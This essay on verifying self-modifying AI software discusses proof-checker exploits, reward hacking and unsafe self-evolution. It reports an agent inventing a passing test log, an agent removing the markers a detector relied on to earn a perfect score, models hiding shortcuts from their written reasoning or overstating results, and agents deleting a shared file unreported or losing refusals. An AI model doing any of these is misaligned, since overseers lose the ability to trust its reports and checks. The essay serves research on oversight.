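Researchers could have a modifier change several ordinary programs over 300 generations, accepting only versions that pass every earlier test, and save each program after 10, 30, 100 and 300 generations. A separate team would write a new program that does the same job as each saved version, without seeing its code. The researchers would then compare each saved version with its new equivalent. Comparing the last version with the first would not be enough, because the last would do more and so would naturally be larger.

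Fresh agents and professional programmers would then receive the same new tasks on either the evolved program or the rewritten one. The researchers would record how long each task took, whether the change was correct and what else it broke. If work on the evolved programs became increasingly slow or error-prone compared with work on the rewritten ones over the generations, repeated modification would be the likely cause. If this happened only with the programmers, companies could leave routine changes to agents but would have to expect people to take longer to audit and repair the code.

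Half of the programmers could also have the archive, which would show how much the recorded reasons help. Testing four stages and two kinds of program, with and without the archive, would require 16 groups. With 20 programmers in each, the study would need 320, about twice as many as Borg and colleagues recruited.

A second lineage could test whether the decay is avoidable. Its evaluator would also reject any version in which a fresh agent needs many more tokens to make the same small change. If that lineage stayed as easy to change as the rewritten programs, the decay would come from what the evaluator rewards, and people could prevent it by changing the evaluator.

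## Can a check be trusted when the software can influence it?

An experiment like that works only if the evaluator keeps measuring what people built it to measure. After three hundred generations, the modifier might have learned to make the test change look easy without making other changes any easier. The same doubt applies to every score in a lineage, because the software under test helps produce the evidence.

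A check can wrongly report that all is well for several reasons, and they need different remedies. The library's count of complaints may miss some, such as those that borrowers make by phone. This is an honest error, and more careful counting would fix it. The modifier and an automated reviewer may also share a blind spot. If neither accounts for renewals, neither will look for the wrong notices that result, and running the same reviewer again will not help. A third possibility is that a new version drops the complaints link from the foot of each email, so complaints fall to zero and the evaluator gives the version a higher score. This is optimisation against the check, and it can happen without any bad intention because selection favours whatever raises the score.

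### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that checking the checker raises the probability that a result is right but never makes it certain. A proof deserves only as much trust as its checker, which also needs checking, and eventually nobody is left to do it. The last checker is usually one person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Having a checker verify itself does not solve the problem, because a fault could make it wrongly report that it is correct.

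*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. If the overseer is itself a general AI, there is no general way to decide whether it will keep its good properties, and adding another overseer moves this same problem up a level. If the overseer is weaker than the system below it, some self-modification can break the rules without the overseer detecting it.

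The usual reply is that a checker can be much simpler than what it checks. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) calls this the de Bruijn criterion, which says that a small checker should guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in a system. HOL Light meets it well. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), its kernel, the part that decides what counts as a proof, is about 400 lines long. Researchers used HOL Light itself to prove the kernel correct, after adding a strong extra axiom required by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They then translated the proof into two related systems, which also accepted it.

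This also seems a good answer to the argument about weaker overseers, at least for claims that someone can state exactly. A proof checker is far weaker than the program that wrote the proof, but as long as it is sound, its weakness only makes the lineage lose some good versions. Yampolskiy's point still holds as a matter of probability, because 400 lines can contain a mistake. How much that matters depends partly on whether anything is searching for the mistake.

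### A small checker under attack

Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, has its own small kernel. In July 2026, Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", and therefore of any theorem. In *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel builds a helper definition when it handles certain nested definitions. If nothing else in the original definition used one of its parameters, the helper omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the value supplied for it.

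Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the bad parameter, so an attacker had to pass the definition directly to the kernel. Someone did this and produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, and the false proof exploited both.

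Using two independent checkers protects well against accidental errors, but much less well against a program that searches for faulty proofs both will accept. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million. If faulty proofs arrive at random, both checkers will accept only one in a trillion. But a program that searches needs to find only one proof that triggers bugs in both checkers, and it can then submit that proof every time.

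Lean's guide to validating proofs similarly recommends one level of checking for honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, and a stricter one for proofs that may have been written to mislead. A modifier that is rewarded for passing checks needs the stricter level, even if nobody designed it to deceive. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug that let one of Lean's proof-writing commands report success without a properly checked theorem. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs, depended on this bug. The paper warns that such models will exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

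AI also helps the people who fix these bugs to find them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model helped find one flaw in Lean's kernel, and that AI testing later uncovered three more soundness problems. An OpenAI agent turned one of those three into two different proofs of "False". Each repair leaves fewer bugs for a modifier to find, although finding four in a few months suggests there may be others.

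The paper lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel, all of which are in use. The first is to recheck proofs with independent programs. Lean hosts several separately written kernels on a public site, where a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that running either one alone would miss. After the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, people ran the proof through several of these checkers. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that one run of nanoda covered 1,484,729 declarations and found no type-checking error. The second is to prove the checker itself correct. *Keel* (2026) does this for a checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, replacing one that people had to trust without proof. The third is to keep the checker small enough for people to read.

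A small checker also needs protection from the software it checks. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that in a language such as C++, a fault anywhere in a program can corrupt the whole run, including a correct checker. It therefore puts the checker in a separate process, which the operating system isolates from the rest. In a self-modifying system, the modifier should have no permission to write to that process or to the files it reads.

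For practical purposes, then, the regress can stop at a small, isolated checker that people have repeatedly tried to break. But a proof checker can only check whether a proof is valid. Most evaluators in self-modifying systems run tests, count things or ask a language model for an opinion, and the software can influence all of these.

### A log of tests that never ran

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could test their own work. When a session's record grew very long, their model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of using its tools.

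The paper's appendix includes an example of an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites. The agent wrote a command for running six tests and then, without running any of them, wrote a log in which all six passed in 0.001 seconds. It explained what each test had supposedly verified and said the speed was expected because the tests only imitated the database.

According to Sakana AI, the invented log became part of the text that the model read before its next step, so the agent later took it as evidence that its changes had passed the check it had skipped.

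Sakana AI lists this among cases in which the system hacked its reward. That seems too harsh for the log alone, because the benchmark ran its own tests to score each agent, so an invented log could not earn points directly. It looks more like an honest error, in the limited sense that nothing rewarded the falsehood. The error is still dangerous, because anyone who read the agent's account without rerunning the tests would have believed it. Comparing the account with a record of the commands the computer had executed would have exposed the error.

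### A perfect score

Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to eliminate these inventions. The code around the model added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a detector counted this as a false report, because the model must have been imitating a tool.

They ran 150 iterations and gave each new agent three tasks. On each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding false reports and, if it earned that point, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, out of a possible 2.0. The agents had instructions not to change the markers and could not see the detector's code while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

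Agent 96 reached 1.67 without gaming anything. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting a result from the model's text when no tool had produced it.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its last change removed the markers and stored the same information under different names. The model now had no markers to copy, so the detector would find nothing even if the model kept inventing results. A code comment describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who did not know what the markers were for could easily have approved it as a cleanup.

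The agent may not have been trying to cheat. It had broken an instruction, but models also do that by accident. The score rewarded agents when the detector reported nothing, so only one of the 150 attempts had to silence it by chance to earn a high score. Selection could then have spread the change, because the system prefers parents with high scores and agent 114's descendants would have inherited it.

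People could not have found the problem from the score, because the score itself was wrong. They found it in the recorded lineage. Anyone who doubted a perfect result after two steps had only two changes to read, and one of them removed the markers. The agent could not edit this record, because a fixed part of the system maintained the archive. If it could have, the researchers might have had to detect the problem from the agent's behaviour alone.

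Another safeguard takes less effort and requires no reading. Before trusting the detector, the researchers could have given the new agent's code a session containing a tool result they had invented. The detector would have failed to flag it, showing them that the absence of a flag was no longer evidence that tool results were real.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and some newer models game their scores much less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December. The tests put agents into 25 scenarios where they could take a shortcut that fools the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the shortcut 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took it 62.8% of the time. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without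 reporting it.

Even at 0.8% per generation, the chance of at least one such shortcut in 300 generations would be about 91%. The true figure is probably lower, because an ordinary generation is less likely to prompt a shortcut than a scenario designed to elicit one. But a single successful shortcut can still matter, because the next version inherits it.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

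A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

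Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so even programs with unrelated faults can fail together.

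The cost of this is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of faults that each of two checkers misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each of two checkers misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, both checkers would miss 55 instead of 10.

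Adding more checkers of the same kind may hardly help. Suppose all the checkers give the same verdict on half of all faults and judge the other half independently. Two checkers together miss 5.5% of faults, as before. Three miss 5.05%, and even a hundred would miss 5%, because extra checkers only help catch the faults they judge independently.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer model from another company may therefore help less than it seems.

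*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This extends earlier findings that models prefer their own answers. In a lineage, this preference could build up. An evaluator that favours code like its own will keep the versions that resemble it, so the modifier and the evaluator may increasingly agree about what is good, including where both are wrong.

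People seem to be more independent of models than models are of each other, although the evidence is limited. In the code-review benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the correlation between the bugs Claude Opus 5 missed and those human reviewers missed works out at about 0.17. The correlation may be higher for bugs that nobody ever finds.

Better information can also make a checker more independent. In one experiment, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Claude models received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which had access to how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The judge may share the model's habits, but it has information about the outcome that the model could not have had. This makes it more credible than a judge that gives a second opinion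 on the same text.

### What a system reports about itself

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if a system reported its own shortcuts. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is useful evidence as long as training does not reward the model for leaving those signs out.

Google penalises models for taking shortcuts during training. In one small run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well, according to a passage from its October report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

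Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and the 26% rise applies to that number. It would have mentioned 89 of them and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioned 80 and left out 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model's behaviour was improving.

The run was small and unrelated to any model that Google released, but a similar run makes the result more convincing. In that run, the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Penalising the reasoning therefore probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

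The same caution applies to the notes in an archive. An evaluator may reasonably reject a change that has no explanation. But if it also lowers the score of every version whose notes describe a weakness, the lineage will eventually contain only versions whose notes describe none, and an auditor will lose the most useful part of the record.

Self-reports can mislead even without such a penalty. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could tell because it had a human result to compare them with.

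That finding could have more than one cause. A model that tries many variants and reports the best will overstate its progress even if every number is accurate, because the best result is partly luck. This would be an honest error that human researchers also make. Training may also have rewarded reports that sound successful. Having the models repeat their best experiment with fresh data would remove the luck, and if they still exaggerated, training would be the more likely explanation.

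Anthropic relies on a model's judgement for one of its main measures of progress. A Claude model reads people's sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

This measure has some independence because it depends partly on whether users had to correct the work. But users will not correct faults they do not notice, and a Claude judge may well miss those faults too, so the 76% probably overestimates how often the work was right. The rise is more believable than the level, since a judge that was equally lenient throughout would still show improvement. However, the rise would be misleading if the newer models had become better at producing work that looks finished, or if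 people had begun to check less. Anthropic could test this by having engineers examine a random sample of the sessions judged successful some months later, when more faults had come to light.

### When self-diagnosis deserves weight

A self-diagnosis deserves the most weight when its conclusion can be checked without relying on the system. For example, a system that reports a crash can supply the input that causes it, and a separate program that the modifier cannot alter can run that input. A false report would fail this test. The program checkers described earlier work similarly.

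When a check has to rely on a language model's opinion, that opinion deserves more trust if the reviewing model has information that the modifier lacked, and if people have measured how often the two miss the same faults. It deserves less if the software has been selected for that reviewer's approval over hundreds of generations. Logs of what the system did should come from code it cannot edit, and people should keep some checks whose results never affect which versions survive.

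An experiment could show how far to trust a particular reviewer. Researchers would start two lineages from the same program and modifier. In one, the reviewer's verdict would decide which versions to keep. In the other, the reviewer would still read every version, but a separate set of tests would decide which to keep. Every 30 generations, the researchers would copy each lineage's current version, plant known faults in the copies and have the reviewer look for them several times. People and a different model would look for the same faults. The modifier would never see the results.

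The pattern of misses would help to identify the cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The reviewer finds a fault on some attempts and misses it on others | Honest error |
| The reviewer always misses certain faults in both lineages, and the other model misses them too | Shared blind spot |
| The reviewer gets worse over the generations, but only where its verdict decides | Optimisation against the check |

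Google's comparison of two training runs was a small version of this design. Planted faults may be easier to find than those a modifier produces, so people would also have to examine some accepted versions closely.

If the reviewer caught all of 300 planted faults, the researchers could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. They would have to repeat the experiment whenever someone replaced the reviewer or the modifier.

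## Can test results identify the safest and most reliable method?

Even if the modifier cannot influence any test and every result is accurate, people still have to decide what the results mean. They may ask a system for the safest and most reliable method, but the safest method may not be the most reliable one.

### Why the most reliable method may not be the safest

A method's reliability is the probability that it meets its goal under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same reminder program may be very reliable with a catalogue that responds every night and unreliable with one that often fails. A method's safety depends on how likely it is to cause each kind of harm and how severe that harm would be.

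Take a hospital program that tells patients each morning which medicines to take. On some mornings the records system does not respond. Method A waits until it does, so some reminders go out late. Method B uses the previous day's list, so nearly all the reminders go out on time, but a few tell a patient to take a medicine that a doctor has just stopped. These are invented results for 100,000 reminders:

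| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and on time | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Late | 1,000 | 90 |
| Wrong medicine | 0 | 10 |

Method B is more reliable, with a success rate of 99.9% against 99.0%. Whether it is also safer depends on how much worse a wrong medicine is than a late reminder. If a late reminder counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong medicine as w units, the totals are:

Harm from A = 1,000

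Harm from B = 90 + 10w

If w is 20, method B does 290 units of harm and is the safer choice. If w is 200, it does 2,090 units and method A is safer. The two methods do equal harm when w is 91. More trials would make the numbers in the table more precise, but they can't determine w, which doctors and patients have to choose. A modifier could suggest a value, but if nobody reviews it, the software sets how much weight a patient's health is given.

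Method A has 1,000 failures and method B has 100, so anyone who counted only failures would not notice that there was a choice to make. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem in self-driving cars, where a safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They found that if the records leave out which kind of failure occurred, even a calculation designed to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

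Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the risk with an alarm depends on how often it misses a danger, how often it goes off for nothing and how well its operators are trained. The risk of a new alarm is therefore easy to judge only if the alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one. Few of a modifier's changes would meet that condition.

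### Trials without a failure

Suppose the doctors decide that fewer than one reminder in 10,000 may name the wrong medicine. The hospital can then work out how much testing it needs to show that the software meets this limit.

Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent and represent real use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

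(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a wrong medicine to lower this bound to one in 10,000. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Method B's true rate is one in 10,000, so a test with 1,000 reminders would miss the danger about 90% of the time.

Drug safety specialists also use the 3/n rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule shows why self-driving cars are hard to assess. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the death rate for human drivers as one per 100 million miles, and cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. The 3/n rule gives about 300 million miles. At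 the time, Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million.

The rule fails if the trials do not represent real use. If the hospital tests method B during a month in which the records system always responds, 30,000 perfect reminders provide no evidence about the old lists. Trials may also depend on one another, since easy conditions can last a long time. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor could justify given this possible dependence. Confidence rose at first with each failure-free trial but eventually fell, because a very long perfect run can also mean that conditions stayed easy.

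### Software that must almost never fail

One failure in 10,000 is a modest goal by aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for systems on civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they could expect to wait 114 years, and one failure would still be poor evidence of the true rate.

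Testing can still take impractically long when testers repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the trend, as they often do in the hope of saving time. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real experiment, in which removing the first six bugs from one program reduced its chance of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would hardly ever cause a failure.

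Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. When its average time between failures was 289 units, it had been tested for 22 times that long. When the average reached 1,054 units, the total testing time was 70 times the new average. Faults that cause frequent errors get repaired early, and those that remain cause errors only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

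They also calculated what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor would need to have seen a billion hours without failure, or have very strong evidence from elsewhere, to conclude that the software has an even chance of running a billion more.

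Most software that modifies itself does not control aircraft, and testers can often run it much faster than its users do. If each simulated reminder takes a tenth of a second, the hospital can run 30,000 in 50 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect.

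### What a change does to earlier evidence

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the hospital sends 500 reminders a day, it needs 60 days of real use to collect 30,000, and a modifier that makes one change a night would replace the program 60 times in those 60 days. Each version would send only 500 real reminders, and a perfect record over 500 shows only that fewer than about one in 170 reminders have the wrong medicine. The hospital can rerun its simulation for every version, but no version would stay in use for the months that might be needed to reveal what the simulation left out.

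Even an attempted repair can make the program worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires tests that support a claim of reliability to use the same version of the software. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates.

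Restarting the count of trials after every repair can be too lenient. Suppose the hospital's program names a wrong medicine on its 5,000th trial and the modifier repairs it. If the hospital restarts the count, it needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If it keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing, it needs about 42,000 more trials, for a total of 47,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that keeping the old record is more cautious. Keeping the record also stops a modifier from erasing its failures by issuing new versions.

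A lineage might instead build on its own history of improvement, as engineers do with machines when they change one weak part at a time and use each new design long enough to establish its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini accept this approach for software only if the interactions between its parts are simple and well understood. They report that in some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against basing safety decisions about self-driving cars on extrapolated trends, though it considers such trends useful for planning.

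Some test results still apply after a change if people can show that the change does not affect what was tested. If the hospital keeps the wording of its emails in a module that cannot access the list of medicines, a new greeting does not invalidate the tests of the list. The old results would also still apply if someone proved that the new version always chooses the same medicines as the old one.

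### The luckiest of eighty

Choosing the version with the best score introduces another error, even when every score is accurate. Suppose a modifier writes 80 variants that are all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of passing any task. The evaluator gives them all 60 tasks. An average variant passes 30, but some will do better by luck. The standard deviation of a score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

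The best of 80 scores typically lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 50 + 2.4 × 6.5 ≈ 66% even though it is no better than the other 79. Luck would lift the best of 80 equal agents only from 20% to about 33%, so it does not explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, but it could easily account for a gain of ten points.

Held-out tests, which play no part in choosing the winner, reveal the error. On 60 fresh tasks, the winning variant would score 50% on average. Larger tests reduce the error. With 6,000 tasks instead of 60, the luckiest of the 80 variants would score less than 52%.

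Held-out test scores become less reliable when a team repeatedly uses them to choose between versions. Suppose a team checks the held-out score in every generation and goes back to an earlier version whenever it falls. The held-out tasks then affect which version survives, even if the modifier never sees them. If 300 versions each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and all take the same 60 held-out tasks, the best will score about 68% by luck. The team can avoid this by drawing new tasks for each important decision, or by saving one set until it has stopped making changes.

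Selection can also invalidate the 3/n rule. Suppose each of 80 versions has a 0.5% chance of failing any given trial. Each version then has a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. But if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is about 41%. A team that picks that version and applies the rule will conclude that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of trials, when the true figure is 0.5%. The rule is valid for a version that the team chose before the test, so a version selected for its results needs a new test.

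### Repairs that passed their tests

Selection can also favour a version that exploits gaps in the tests. Automatic program repair tools provided clear examples in 2015. They tried many small changes to a faulty program and looked for a version that passed every test.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that three of these tools had produced. Most did not pass the tests, which the tools' developers had run incorrectly. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Some removed useful functions or introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools.

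*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) judged automated repairs by a second set of tests that the repair tools had not used. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to introduce a fault as to fix one. Repairs were better when the original tests covered more of the program. Novice programmers made the same kind of mistake, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

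Those tools had no information about what a program was for. A language model can read the fault report, the documentation and the surrounding code, so it should be much less likely to delete a function just to pass a test. The problem is now smaller, but some of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected had passed their tests and still broke other code.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

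Tests of how well an agent does its job usually don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests or protects private information. Two studies measured what happens to these behaviours when agents adapt to succeed at ordinary tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared agents before and after they had changed themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent solved problems from SWE-bench for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. In another, a system spent 20 iterations improving an agent's workflow, the order of steps it follows, on programming exercises. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code:

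| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Stored strategies: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| New workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| New workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and then combined them or chose one. This tends to improve ordinary code, but when the request was harmful, the workflow favoured the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

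Models that retrained themselves on tasks they had generated also gradually became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that learned from stored experience changed abruptly instead. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten safety questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An auditor who relied on a test from round 50 would have been wrong about the agent by round 60.

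Shao and colleagues also found that agents created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence about self-modification because there is no earlier figure for comparison, and the models may have written insecure tools from the start.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a closer comparison. Its agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent could change itself during five tasks, then took five safety tests with further changes switched off. It could change its instructions, memory or tools, but not the model's weights. A second agent that never changed took the same safety tests. Every safety test could be completed without causing harm.

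Across three models, the agents that had changed completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for those that had not. They also behaved unsafely more often. Across all the versions of the safety tests that the researchers tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer than one based only on the resulting 720 tests, in which the changed agents behaved unsafely 43.9% of the time and the unchanged agents never did. Those 720 tests greatly exaggerate the difference because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass safely and the changed one would fail.

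Even this difference may be somewhat overstated, because the search still targeted failures by the changed agents. But it is unlikely to be due to chance, since only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, compared with 242 in which only the unchanged agent failed. Adaptation therefore made agents less safe overall, although it made them safer in many cases.

Agents that could rewrite their tools did worst in the final tests, failing 55.8% of them. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, whereas they had previously been hidden by default. Such a tool works in a task that requires the details, but then discloses them in a later task where they aren't needed. The failure rate also differed between models, at 60.8% with Kimi K2.5 and 30.0% with GPT 5.6 Luna.

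### Making safety a condition of survival

Developers of these systems can reply that the agents became less safe because nobody selected for safety. In SEABENCH, the agents received feedback only on whether they completed a task, not on whether they did so safely. A system that also ran safety tests in every generation could reject a new tool the first time it disclosed private information.

The reply is reasonable, but neither study tested it. The closest results come from simpler remedies. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its stored strategies as references and make its own decisions. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A similar instruction in the new workflow reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 83.1% to 77.5%. Extra safety training for a model that had retrained itself also restored only part of the safety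 it had lost.

Das and colleagues had more success with a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning and blocked responses that looked dangerous. In a test with Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool.

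How a system selects for safety also matters. Suppose the hospital's evaluator gives one point for each correct reminder and subtracts 20 for each wrong medicine. A new version that sends 300 more correct reminders and ten more wrong medicines gains 100 points, so the evaluator accepts it. If the hospital instead rejects every version that exceeds a fixed rate of wrong medicines, more correct reminders cannot make up for exceeding that rate. However, the lineage may stop improving if the modifier cannot find a version that meets the limit.

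Either way, the hospital can select only against harms that the tests reveal. A version that names the wrong medicine once in 10,000 reminders will usually pass a safety test of 1,000 reminders. Like other tests, safety tests also become less reliable as they are reused over many generations, so the hospital would need new ones.

Researchers could test how far selecting agents for safety also reduces harms that the selection tests do not cover. SEABENCH covers four kinds of harm: disclosing private information, applying a rule in the wrong setting, stating things without evidence and skipping safeguards such as asking for permission. Researchers could evolve one group of agents in which only those that pass tests for two of these harms survive, and another group without any safety tests. If the first group also did better on the other two harms, people could be more confident that it would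 avoid harms they had not thought of. If it improved only on the harms it was selected for, they would have to assume that each safety test covers little beyond its own cases.

### When a system could choose its own method

The evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the library, a wrong notice requires only an apology, so the librarian could let the modifier choose a method once it has compared the options on a few thousand past loans, using her definition of a wrong notice.

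To identify the safest and most reliable method, the hospital's doctors would still have to list the possible harms, decide how much worse a wrong medicine is than a late reminder, and set the highest rate of harm they will accept. The system could then compare methods on one set of cases, choose one and stop changing it. People who had no part in the choice would test that version on at least 30,000 new cases, including enough from mornings when the records system fails.

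After that, the hospital could introduce the method in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which an operator of self-driving cars starts with limited use and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The hospital might begin with one ward, where a nurse checks each reminder. If the records system behaves differently from the simulation, the nurse might notice before the program reaches every patient.

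All this would justify one choice. To let the system make later choices without so much checking, people would need evidence about how well it chooses. Littlewood and Strigini offer a simple calculation for a method of developing software that has succeeded every time so far. If someone starts with no opinion about it and sees n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

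(n + 1) / (n + 2)

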